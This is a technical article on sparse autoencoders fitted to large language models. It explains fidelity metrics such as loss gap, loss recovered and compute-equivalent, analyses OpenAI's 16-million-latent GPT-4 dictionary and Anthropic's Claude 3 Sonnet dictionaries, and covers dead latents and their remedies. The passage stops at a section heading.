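# Sparse autoencoders on large language models: the loss they add, the compute they cost, and what this implies for efficiency

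## What is measured when a sparse autoencoder stands in for a model's activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates the internal activations of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, fit SAEs to large language models because many of the directions match something a person can name, such as surnames, legal terms or apostrophes. The approximation loses information, so the language model predicts text less well when the SAE's output replaces the original activation. The size of this drop in performance limits how much of the model the dictionary can explain, and a very large drop would also be a reason not to use such dictionaries to build models that need less compute. Published figures for the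 drop use several units, and the same result can look good in one unit and bad in another.

### The residual stream and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. In a transformer, the standard design, each token position has a vector of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it, first through an attention sublayer, which brings in information from other tokens, and then through an MLP sublayer, which works on each position separately. The final vector determines the probabilities for the next token. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones. A large error in the stream therefore affects every later layer. A large error in one sublayer's output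 is usually only a small error in the stream, because the sublayer contributes a small fraction of the total.

The individual coordinates of these vectors are poor units of analysis. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input that the model represents as a direction. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other, so one active feature looks like faint activity in the others. If most features are absent from most inputs, though, overlapping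 features are rarely active together, and a nonlinear function can filter out the faint activity.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. They trained a model to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. With dense features, the model kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, as a pentagon. In an opposite pair, one feature pushes a number up and the other pushes it down, so the positive part gives the first feature and the negative part gives the second. The readout fails only when both are present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, quantified the error when two features share one dimension.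 Every purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. With a ReLU (the function that turns negative numbers into zero), the unexplained share approaches zero as the features become rarer.

For large language models, all this is still a hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. For instance, days of the week can lie on a circle. The hypothesis matters for efficiency because Elhage and colleagues also suggested that trained networks may be noisily simulating larger, much sparser ones. If so, a dictionary that recovered the features would be a list of the larger network's units.

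### The dictionary and its training

If an activation is a sum of a few unknown directions, finding those directions from many examples is an old problem called sparse dictionary learning. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) uses an autoencoder to solve it. The dictionary has to be wide because it needs at least as many entries as there are features to give each feature its own entry. Each activation also has to use only a few entries, because without that constraint a wide dictionary can represent the same vector in infinitely many ways.

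The encoder turns an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers into a much longer list of $M$ numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The column $d_i$ of the decoder matrix is the $i$-th direction in the dictionary, and $f_i(x)$ is how much of it goes into the reconstruction. Lieberum and colleagues call the dictionary's entries latents and keep "feature" for the concept that the model supposedly represents, because nobody knows in advance whether the two coincide. Cunningham and colleagues used some dictionaries with only twice as many latents as the activation has dimensions, while Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, went up to 16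 million.

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus, in most designs, a penalty $S$ on using many latents:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The function $\sigma$ and the penalty together enforce sparsity, and three combinations recur in the literature:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and charges for the sum of the rest, $S = \sum_i f_i$.
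- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values, sets all others to zero and needs no penalty.
- JumpReLU sets to zero every value below a threshold that training adjusts for each latent, and charges for the number of latents left, $S = \|f\|_0$.

The L1 penalty makes reconstructions less accurate because it grows with the size of each activation, so training pushes activations below their true values. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this shrinkage with a single latent whose activation $f$ should be 1. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 1$, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + f$, which is lowest at $f = 1/2$, even though $f = 1$ would give a perfect reconstruction. JumpReLU autoencoders avoid this shrinkage by penalizing the number of active latents instead of their sizes. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues,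 2024) found that they reconstructed activations of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 at least as faithfully as TopK autoencoders did at equal sparsity.

### Splicing, and four numbers

Squared error on activations leaves open whether the language model still works. To find out, researchers splice the SAE into it:

1. Run the model on text that the SAE did not train on and record the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat.
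2. Run the same text again up to the chosen layer and take the activation $x$ at each token.
3. Encode $x$ to $f(x)$ and decode that to $\hat{x}$.
4. Put $\hat{x}$ where $x$ was and let the remaining layers run as usual.
5. Record the cross-entropy again and compare.

Write $CE(x)$ for the cross-entropy of the untouched model and $CE(\hat{x})$ for that of the spliced one. The loss gap is the difference:

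$$\Delta = CE(\hat{x}) - CE(x)$$

Lieberum and colleagues call it delta loss and use it as their primary measure of fidelity. A gap of $\Delta$ nats means that splicing multiplies the probability of the correct token by $e^{-\Delta}$, as a geometric average over tokens. This factor is 0.90 for a gap of 0.1 nats and about one half for 0.7 nats.

A raw gap has no built-in scale, and many papers supply one by asking how much worse things would get with no activation at all. They delete it, by setting it either to zero or to its average over many tokens, and report the loss recovered:

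$$1 - \frac{CE(\hat{x}) - CE(x)}{CE(\text{deleted}) - CE(x)}$$

A perfect SAE scores 100%, and one whose output is no better than deleting the activations scores 0%. Gao and colleagues distrust this scale and prefer the compute-equivalent, which is the share of the original pretraining compute needed to train a model as good as the one with the SAE spliced in.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) needs no second run of the language model. With $\bar{x}$ for the mean activation,

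$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

so that 0 is perfect and 1 is what a constant guess at the mean would earn. Finally, L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, $\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)\|_0$. It measures how sparse the description is and carries no information about whether the description is accurate.

### One SAE, two verdicts

Suppose a model has a cross-entropy of 2.0 nats. Splicing in an SAE raises this to 2.5, and setting the activation to zero raises it to 12.0. The SAE therefore adds 0.5 nats of loss, which cuts the probability of the correct token by about 40%, severe damage for a language model. Yet the loss recovered is $1 - 0.5/10 = 95\%$. This percentage is high only because zeroing the activation damages the model so badly that the denominator is large. If setting the activation to its mean gives a cross-entropy of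 7.0 instead of 12.0, the same SAE recovers 90%. Shi and colleagues warn that published scores use both kinds of deletion and that scores based on one can't be compared with scores based on the other.

Real models behave the same way. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in their paper on Gated SAEs, published full results for ordinary ReLU SAEs on Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, with 196,608 latents each. The untouched model's cross-entropy was 2.5426. Subtraction gives the loss gaps in this selection:

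| Where the SAE sits | L0 | Spliced | Set to zero | Loss gap | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 17.5 | 3.1947 | 30.3588 | 0.652 | 97.66% |
| MLP output, layer 13 | 11.3 | 2.5647 | 2.5878 | 0.022 | 50.99% |
| Residual stream, layer 20 | 10.4 | 3.9277 | 19.5891 | 1.385 | 91.87% |
| Residual stream, layer 20 | 46.4 | 2.8922 | 19.5891 | 0.350 | 97.95% |
| Attention output, layer 27 | 0.0 | 2.4291 | 3.0819 | −0.114 | 121.03% |

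At layer 13, the residual-stream SAE adds about thirty times as much loss as the MLP SAE, yet it scores nearly twice as high on loss recovered. This happens because loss recovered compares using the SAE with deleting the activation entirely. Deleting the residual stream raises cross-entropy to 30.4, while a model that gave equal probability to each of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would score about 12.5. Deleting the MLP output adds only 0.045 nats, so an SAE that recovers just half of that still adds very little loss. Both percentages are arithmetically correct, but the loss gap is the better measure of the effect of using the SAE in place of the activation.

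FVU can also mislead, because it weights directions by how much they vary, not by how they affect later layers. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly comparable FVU across the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs, but a consistently higher loss gap in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues, in an experiment reviewed by Shi and colleagues, reported a more extreme case. They split the vectors for various concepts into a small component, with 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the small component for another concept's put that concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The experiment used proprietary models and has no known replication, but if the result holds, an SAE could reproduce over 90% of such a vector's variance and still miss most of what drives the model's answer.

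### Why a score needs its settings

With $k$ latents active, the reconstruction can only be a combination of $k$ directions. Allowing one more can lower the best achievable error but never raise it, so fidelity trades off against sparsity. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial when about as many latents are active as the activation has dimensions, but the description is then as long as the activation vector and teaches us nothing. In the table's two layer-20 rows, going from about 10 active latents to about 46 cuts the loss gap by three quarters. The number of active latents (L0) also affects which directions the SAE finds. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that too few active latents push training towards mixtures of correlated features, and too many allow degenerate mixtures.

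Width matters too, because a wider dictionary offers more candidates when choosing the same number of latents. For this reason, Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare reconstruction errors across widths. The nominal width can also overstate how many latents a dictionary uses. In another of the Gemma-7B dictionaries at layer 20, only 12.3% of the latents were alive. The rest were dead, meaning they practically never fire, so this was in effect a dictionary of some 24,000 entries. It left a slightly larger gap (0.394) than the dictionary with an L0 of 46.4, although its own L0 was 124.8.

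The same percentage of loss recovered also corresponds to different amounts of added loss at different layers. Setting the residual stream of Gemma-7B to zero raises the loss by 27.8 nats at layer 13 and 9.9 nats at layer 27, so 95% loss recovered would mean an added loss of 1.4 nats at layer 13 and 0.5 nats at layer 27.

The choice of evaluation text can distort a score, as the last row of the table shows. The SAE in that row has an L0 that rounds to zero and outputs nearly the same vector for every token, yet it "recovered" 121% of the loss because the model predicted better with that vector than with its own activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that their text differed from Gemma's pretraining data, and that replacing the attention output with its mean lowered the loss on this text. Studies also differ in passage length, which can affect the loss because language models tend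 to predict later positions better than early ones. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens, while Lieberum and colleagues used sequences of 1,024.

Even when every setting is reported, a sparse autoencoder can score perfectly with a useless dictionary. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, an infinitely wide dictionary with latents packed so densely that every possible activation has its own. Each token then needs only one latent, so L0 is 1 and both FVU and the loss gap are 0, but the dictionary is just a list of points with no structure.

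Milder versions of this appear at finite size. Shi and colleagues report a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with two true features. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower training loss than the best possible dictionary of two latents. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on data built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two popular kinds, JumpReLU and a variant of TopK, explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the directions.

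## GPT-4: a dictionary of 16 million latents

In June 2024 OpenAI described a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for GPT-4. When the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer, GPT-4 predicts text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on loss recovered. Gao and colleagues report both numbers in the paper, the second only in a footnote. OpenAI's accompanying post, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), mentions only the first, as performance equal to that of a model trained with "roughly 10x less compute".

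### The experiment

The SAE is a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents. It reads the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Gao and colleagues chose this depth because a late layer should contain many features without yet being specialised for predicting the next token. They subtracted the mean of each activation's coordinates and scaled the result to length one, so that tokens with very large activations did not dominate training. They trained the SAE on 40 billion tokens, in contexts of 64 tokens each. Only 7% of the latents were dead at the end, because the encoder was initialised as the transpose of the decoder and an extra loss term trained dead latents.

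Two of these choices affect the loss gap, in opposite directions. When Gao and colleagues spliced SAEs into different layers of GPT-2 small, a much smaller OpenAI model from 2019, the added loss grew with depth. If GPT-4 behaves the same way, an SAE at an earlier layer would have added less loss. They also found that tokens later in a context are harder to reconstruct, probably because more features are present there. Contexts of 64 tokens leave out nearly all of those later positions, so the SAE might do worse on long documents.

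### From a loss gap to a share of compute

The compute-equivalent needs a curve that relates training compute to loss. Suppose that a family of language models follows a power law,

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-b}$$

where $C$ is the training compute, $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute (text is partly unpredictable), and $A$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the family. Let $C_0$ be the compute that went into the original model. The part of its loss that more compute could still remove, the reducible loss, is

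$$R = L(C_0) - E = A\,C_0^{-b}$$

Splicing adds the loss gap $\Delta$. The compute-equivalent is the fraction $f$ for which a model trained with $f\,C_0$ would have the same loss as the spliced one:

$$E + A\,(f\,C_0)^{-b} = E + R + \Delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad R\,f^{-b} = R + \Delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = \left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{R}\right)^{-1/b}$$

The result depends strongly on the outer exponent, which is $-20$ when $b = 0.05$. A compute-equivalent of 10% then requires $\Delta/R = 10^{0.05} - 1 = 0.122$, so the splice has raised the reducible loss by about 12%. Even a 1% rise would be equivalent to losing 18% of the compute. The effect is this large because language models improve slowly with scale. Ten times the compute removes only 11% of the reducible loss, so adding a similar amount back cancels a tenfold increase in compute.

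The exponent of 0.05 is an assumption. Gao and colleagues had access to a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup, which could supply such a curve, but they don't give the curve or say how they obtained the 10%. The next table shows how the results change with the exponent. The middle column gives the rise in reducible loss if the compute-equivalent is 10%, and the last column gives the compute-equivalent if the rise is 12.2%.

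| Assumed exponent $b$ | Rise in reducible loss if the compute-equivalent is 10% | Compute-equivalent if reducible loss rises by 12.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 7.2% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 12.2% | 10% |
| 0.07 | 17.5% | 19% |
| 0.10 | 25.9% | 32% |
| 0.15 | 41.3% | 46% |

So the same increase in loss could be equivalent to losing half the compute or nearly all of it. The size of the reducible loss matters about as much. With a gap of 0.1 nats and $b$ still at 0.05, the compute-equivalent is 38% for a model with 2 nats of reducible loss, 15% for one with 1 nat, and 2.6% for one with half a nat. A better model has less reducible loss, so an SAE that adds the same number of nats has a lower compute-equivalent on it. Comparing this measure across models therefore requires the raw gaps as well.

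### Why 98.2% is compatible with 10%

A loss recovered of 98.2% means that the splice does 1.8% of the damage that setting the residual stream to zero would do. Write $D$ for that damage in nats, so that $\Delta = 0.018\,D$. The compute-equivalent gave $\Delta = 0.122\,R$ at an exponent of 0.05. Both hold if

$$D = \frac{0.122}{0.018}\,R \approx 6.8\,R$$

This requires only that deleting the stream adds about seven times the model's reducible loss, which is plausible. In Gemma-7B, zeroing the stream adds 17.0 nats at layer 20 and 9.9 nats at layer 27. If the increase in GPT-4 is in the same range, the missing 1.8% equals 0.18 to 0.31 nats, which would cut the probability of the correct token by 16 to 26%. This is only a rough estimate because the range comes from a different model.

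Gao and colleagues also provide some direct evidence by plotting the loss gap for much less accurate SAEs on GPT-4, with about 128 active latents per token and an FVU of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. The gaps run from about 0.4 to 1, though Gao and colleagues have less confidence in these runs than in the corresponding ones on GPT-2 small. A dictionary of 16 million latents should do better, so a gap of 0.2 or 0.3 nats would be consistent with these results.

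The compute-equivalent is the more informative of the two figures for judging the spliced model as a language model, because it compares that model with other working models. But it depends on a curve that nobody outside OpenAI can check. The raw gap in loss would have been more useful than either figure.

### What the 10% does not mean

The spliced model takes more compute to run than GPT-4, because every layer of GPT-4 still runs and the SAE adds its own computation. The encoder computes a value for each of the 16 million latents before keeping the $k$ largest, which requires one weight per latent for every dimension of the residual stream. OpenAI has not disclosed the number of dimensions. If it were 10,000, the encoder alone would have about 168 billion weights.

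Ability isn't proportional to compute, so the spliced GPT-4 hasn't lost 90% of its abilities. At an exponent of 0.05, a tenfold cut in compute raises the reducible loss by only 12%. Models with equal loss can also have different skills. A model trained from scratch on a tenth of the compute has learned less in general, whereas the spliced GPT-4 keeps all of its weights and loses the information that the dictionary fails to reconstruct at one layer. Its failures could be more uneven, with some rare subjects gone and others intact. This is hard to judge because Gao and colleagues don't report how the spliced model does on tests of ability.

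In another respect the 10% is too generous, at least as a measure of how much of GPT-4 people understand. It counts everything that passes through the dictionary, whether or not anyone can interpret the latents involved. Gao and colleagues say that a large fraction of the randomly sampled activations, especially in GPT-4, don't yet correspond to a single concept. On GPT-2 small they also tested how much of the model survives if only the explained part passes through:

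1. For each latent, an automatic method wrote an explanation in the form of short token patterns with wildcards.
2. The explanations predicted how active each latent should be on new text.
3. The decoder turned these predicted values, instead of the real ones, into an activation, and the model ran on from there.

In the best case, the result beat a bigram model, a very weak baseline that predicts each token from only the one before it. The explanations still missed most of what the SAE's own reconstruction preserved. Such simple patterns can't describe a complicated latent, so better explanations would presumably narrow the difference.

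Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train the 16-million-latent SAE to convergence, so the 10% also isn't the best this design could achieve.

An outsider can't reproduce the figure, because several of the quantities behind it are missing from the paper:

- the raw loss gap in nats
- the number of active latents $k$ in the 16-million-latent SAE
- the curve that turns a loss into a share of GPT-4's pretraining compute
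- the width of GPT-4's residual stream
- the compute spent on training the SAE

The compute used for training can be partly estimated. Gao and colleagues wrote code that skips the multiplications by zero, so the encoder's forward pass is the only step that still involves every latent. For $n$ latents and a stream of width $d$, this step takes about $2nd$ operations per token. Over 40 billion tokens, that makes $1.3 \times 10^{18}\,d$ operations, or about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ if the width were 10,000. The true total is higher because GPT-4 also had to run on all those tokens to produce the activations.

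### How the error falls with width and sparsity

The SAE had not converged, so a larger dictionary or a longer training run might have helped. Gao and colleagues fitted scaling laws that give some idea of how much. The laws predict the FVU, which the paper calls normalised mean squared error, rather than the loss gap. But for dictionaries that differ only in width, the researchers found that the loss gap follows a clean power law in the FVU, so a lower FVU means a smaller gap.

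Their joint law for width $n$ and number of active latents $k$, fitted to SAEs on GPT-4, is

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26 \ln k \,-\, 0.017 \ln n \,-\, 0.042 \ln k \ln n} \;+\; e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \ln k}$$

The paper writes "log" without naming a base, but only natural logarithms give errors in the range that it plots.

For a fixed $k$, the expression before the plus sign is a power law in $n$ with exponent $-0.017 - 0.042 \ln k$, which is $-0.163$ for $k = 32$ and $-0.221$ for $k = 128$. Doubling the width therefore removes 11% of this part of the error for $k = 32$ and 14% for $k = 128$. The expression after the plus sign does not contain $n$. It is the irreducible term, the error that the law predicts will remain however wide the dictionary is. The table gives the law's predictions for $2^{24}$ latents (about 16.8 million) and, as a very long extrapolation, for $2^{40}$ (about 1.1 trillion).

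| Latents | $k$ | Part that shrinks with width | Irreducible part | Predicted FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.8 million | 32 | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 |
| 16.8 million | 128 | 0.054 | 0.177 | 0.231 |
| 1.1 trillion | 32 | 0.016 | 0.199 | 0.215 |
| 1.1 trillion | 128 | 0.005 | 0.177 | 0.182 |

At 16 million latents, two-thirds of the predicted error at $k = 32$ and three-quarters at $k = 128$ would remain however wide the dictionary became. OpenAI suggested that a full map of a frontier model's concepts may need billions or trillions of latents. According to this law, even a trillion would leave about a fifth of the variance unexplained.

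That fifth is uncertain, because the law describes SAEs trained to convergence and the plotted fit only covers widths below a million latents. The values at 16 million are therefore predictions about an SAE that nobody trained to convergence, and the values at a trillion are much less certain. The irreducible term also can't be literally correct, because a large enough dictionary could reproduce any activation exactly. Gao and colleagues did not expect to need the term, but they kept it because the fits were substantially worse without it. They suspect that part of the activation has too little structure for a dictionary to learn.

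A different fit in the same paper also casts doubt on the size of this term. It gives the lowest error reachable with a given amount of SAE training compute, without waiting for convergence:

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

Here $C$ is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The constant is 0.09, about half of what the joint law gives. The joint law's irreducible term would fall to 0.09 only with about 360,000 active latents per token, far outside the range where the law applies. Because two fits to SAEs on the same model disagree by a factor of two, the safest reading is that some error shrinks very slowly or not at all, and that its size is uncertain.

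Both laws imply that scaling up reduces the error slowly. Under the compute law, ten times more compute removes about 18% of the error above the constant. An SAE trained with one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute would have an FVU of 0.24. One trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would still have an FVU of 0.15, if the curve held over five more orders of magnitude.

A wider SAE also needs more training tokens. For an SAE on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to converge grows roughly as $n^{0.65}$, and the compute per token grows in proportion to $n$, so the total compute grows as $n^{1.65}$. Going from 16 million latents to a billion would take close to a thousand times the compute. That is probably an underestimate, since Gao and colleagues point out that the token count can't keep growing more slowly than the width forever, because each latent would eventually receive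 almost no data.

Using more latents per token is the other way to lower the error, and it makes each description longer. The joint law predicts that going from 32 to 128 active latents in a dictionary of 16 million cuts the FVU from 0.30 to 0.23. That is about four-fifths of the drop it predicts for widening the dictionary to a trillion latents at $k = 32$. The paper's preprint shows that the autoencoder has to be trained with the larger number of active latents. When Gao and colleagues let finished TopK autoencoders use more latents than in training, reconstruction improved for values slightly above the original $k$ and then became substantially worse. Training on several values of $k$ at once solved this but gave slightly worse results at the original $k$.

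The joint law may also understate how much a larger $k$ helps the language model. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with targets of 80 and 160 active latents on Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. Raising the target from 80 to 160 barely changed the explained variance but generally improved the spliced model's loss. The dictionaries had at most about 65,000 latents and the models were small, so the result may not carry over to GPT-4.

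### Larger models need larger dictionaries

Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs with $k = 32$ on models from the GPT-4 family, with pretraining compute ranging from about a millionth of GPT-4's to GPT-4's own. SAEs on larger models needed more latents to reach the same error. Adding latents also reduced the error more slowly on larger models, so the number of extra latents a larger model needs than a smaller one grows as the target error gets lower.

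This makes it harder to repeat the exercise on a stronger model with a similar budget, though holding $k$ at 32 may exaggerate the problem. If a larger model represents more features on each token, the same 32 latents have to cover more of them. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from a need for a wider dictionary.

The conference version, published at ICLR in 2025, reports the same main results as the 2024 preprint, including the 10%, the 98.2%, the 7% and all six constants of the joint law. A search found no comparable splice result for a frontier model newer than GPT-4. The more recent measurements by He and colleagues cover models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and don't include compute-equivalents. It is therefore unknown whether the 10% would be higher or lower on the best models of 2026. The scaling results suggest that a dictionary of the same size would have a larger reconstruction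 error on a better model, and any given gap would be a larger fraction of that model's smaller reducible loss.

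## Claude 3 Sonnet: dead latents and missing features

A few weeks before OpenAI described its SAE for GPT-4, Anthropic published three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized production model at the time. The widest had 34 million latents, twice as many as OpenAI's, but about 65% of them were dead when training ended. Dead latents are mostly a training fault, and later methods prevent most of them. The SAE was also missing many features, meaning concepts that Sonnet can use but that have no latent of their own in the dictionary. Finding these takes more latents, more data and far more compute.

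Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained the SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Sonnet, using a ReLU with an L1 penalty. They counted a latent as dead if it did not fire on any of 10 million tokens. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their percentages.

| Latents | Share dead | Latents alive | Latents dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | 0.02 million |
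| 4.19 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1.5 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 21.8 million |

The third dictionary was eight times as wide as the second but had only 4.3 times as many live latents. It's unclear how much the extra width improved accuracy, because Templeton and colleagues give the same two bounds on quality for all three SAEs: an L0 below 300 and at least 65% of the variance explained, which means an FVU of at most 0.35.

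### How a latent dies

Training changes a latent only when the latent fires. Write $w_i$ for the encoder weights of latent $i$, $b_i$ for its bias and $d_i$ for its decoder direction. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i}\,x & \text{if } w_i\cdot x + b_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial\, \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\partial d_i} = -2 f_i\,(x-\hat{x})$$

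If updates leave $w_i\cdot x + b_i$ negative on every token, both gradients are always zero and the latent's weights stop changing. In a TopK autoencoder, the same happens to a latent whose value is positive but never among the $k$ largest.

The L1 penalty makes dead latents more likely. A new latent points in a random direction, so at first its output rarely improves the reconstruction, while the penalty pushes its activation down each time it fires. Anthropic's February *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes the penalty as killing off latents before they reach a useful direction.

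Each latent in a wider dictionary has fewer chances to learn a feature. With at most 300 latents active per token, the average latent in the 1-million dictionary fires on at most one token in 3,500. In the 34-million dictionary it fires on at most one in 112,000, so the same text provides about a thirtieth as many updates per latent. Latents for common patterns take up many of the 300 places, so others fire less often than these averages.

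Some latents are dead even before training starts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced this to coordinates that are large and nearly constant across all inputs. If one coordinate is always about 1,000 and a latent gives it a weight of −0.01, that coordinate contributes −10 on every input, which the rest of the activation may never outweigh. They measure the severity as $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, the size of the mean activation relative to its variation. For a ReLU, the predicted share of latents that never fire at the start is

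$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $C \approx 4.26$ for a test on 100,000 samples. The formula gives almost no dead latents at $\gamma = 1$, 20% at $\gamma = 5$ and 39% at $\gamma = 15$, which is roughly the value for the protein model AlphaFold3. It can't explain the rise from 2% to 65% on Sonnet, though. The formula does not contain the width, and all three SAEs read the same activations.

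Simon and colleagues also found that dead latents can revive, because other weights keep changing. A bias shared by all latents can shift enough to raise a dead latent above zero, or another latent can shrink and free a place among the $k$ largest. The bias shifts slowly when $\gamma$ is large. On artificial data with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75 to 90% of the latents were still dead after 2 million training steps.

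### What 22 million dead latents cost

Each latent has one encoder weight and one decoder weight per dimension of the residual stream, plus a bias. So 65% of the 34-million dictionary's parameters belonged to latents that never fired in the test, whatever the width of the stream. Anthropic did not disclose that width. The discussion under *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, includes two guesses, about 8,200 dimensions and about 12,000. With 8,192 dimensions, the dictionary would have 550 billion parameters, including 357 billion in dead latents. With 12,288, it would have 825 billion, including 536 billion in dead latents.

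Templeton and colleagues state that the compute for training an SAE grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps, so about 65% of the training compute went to latents that ended up dead. The share would be smaller with code like OpenAI's, which skips most of the work on inactive latents. Neither share includes the compute used to run Sonnet to produce the activations.

Anthropic couldn't have avoided this waste by training a dictionary of 12 million latents, because many of those would presumably have died too, as 35% did in the 4-million-latent dictionary. But the waste is limited to training, because deleting dead latents doesn't change the SAE's output. Anyone using the dictionary needs to store and run only the live third.

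### Resampling and ghost gradients

The earliest remedy for dead latents is resampling. At intervals during training, researchers find the latents that have not fired for a long time and give them new weights that point towards activations the SAE reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues did this four times per run for the ReLU autoencoders they trained on GPT-2 small as a comparison for their TopK design.

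The new weights given to dead latents seem to matter. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda re-initialised dead latents without aiming them at poorly reconstructed activations. About 60% of his latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, while in Anthropic's original 4% were dead and 7% fired that rarely. He suspected that the simpler resampling caused this but did not confirm it. Removing the rare latents, which made up most of his dictionary, lowered his score only from 92% to 91%.

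Resampling is still in use, but newer SAEs with learned thresholds may also need the thresholds of resampled latents to be reset. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes such SAEs whose reconstructions collapsed during training on a 3-billion-parameter model. The runs that reset the thresholds stayed stable, whereas every run without the reset became unstable at some point.

Ghost gradients avoid the interruptions. The method computes a separate reconstruction from the dead latents alone and sends gradients back through it, moving those latents in a direction that would reduce the error. Anthropic found that the method was a big improvement for one-layer models but made little difference for larger ones. It also found a bug that had applied ghost gradients to every latent at the start of training, and removing the bug made the results worse. By April 2024 Anthropic had dropped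 both ghost gradients and resampling. Its *Circuits Updates* (2024) for that month report that, without either method, fewer than 1% of latents were dead in dictionaries of up to a few million latents.

### Initialising the encoder as the decoder's transpose

The April recipe, which Anthropic then used for Sonnet, starts each latent with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder. A calculation with a single latent shows why this helps. Let $w$ and $d$ have length one, and let the latent fire with strength $f = w\cdot x$. Its output changes the squared error from $\|x\|^2$ to

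$$\|x - f d\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2f\,(d\cdot x) + f^2$$

If $d$ is a random direction unrelated to $w$, then $d\cdot x$ is zero on average, so firing raises the error by $f^2$ and training reduces the latent's activation. If $d = w$, then $d\cdot x = f$ and firing lowers the error by $f^2$, so the latent is useful from the first training step.

Yet 65% of the latents in the widest Sonnet SAE died despite this initialisation. One possible reason is that many such latents together overshoot. With $M$ latents in random directions of length $c$ and no biases, about half fire on any token. In a residual stream of $n$ dimensions, their outputs add up, on average, to

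$$\hat{x} \approx \frac{M c^2}{2n}\,x$$

Anthropic gives $c = 0.1$ as a reasonable length in most cases. If the stream has 8,192 dimensions, the initial reconstruction would be 0.6 times the activation with 1 million latents, 2.6 times with 4 million and 20 times with 34 million. To correct an overshoot of that size, training would have to push nearly all active latents down at once, and some could stay below zero permanently. This is a guess, because Anthropic adjusted $c$ by hand to the width and may have used a smaller value for Sonnet. But the April update notes that the error at initialisation grew with width and might cause problems in very wide dictionaries. Anthropic's recipe from January 2025 multiplies the initial encoder weights by $n/M$, which cancels the growth.

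### The auxiliary loss, and OpenAI's 7%

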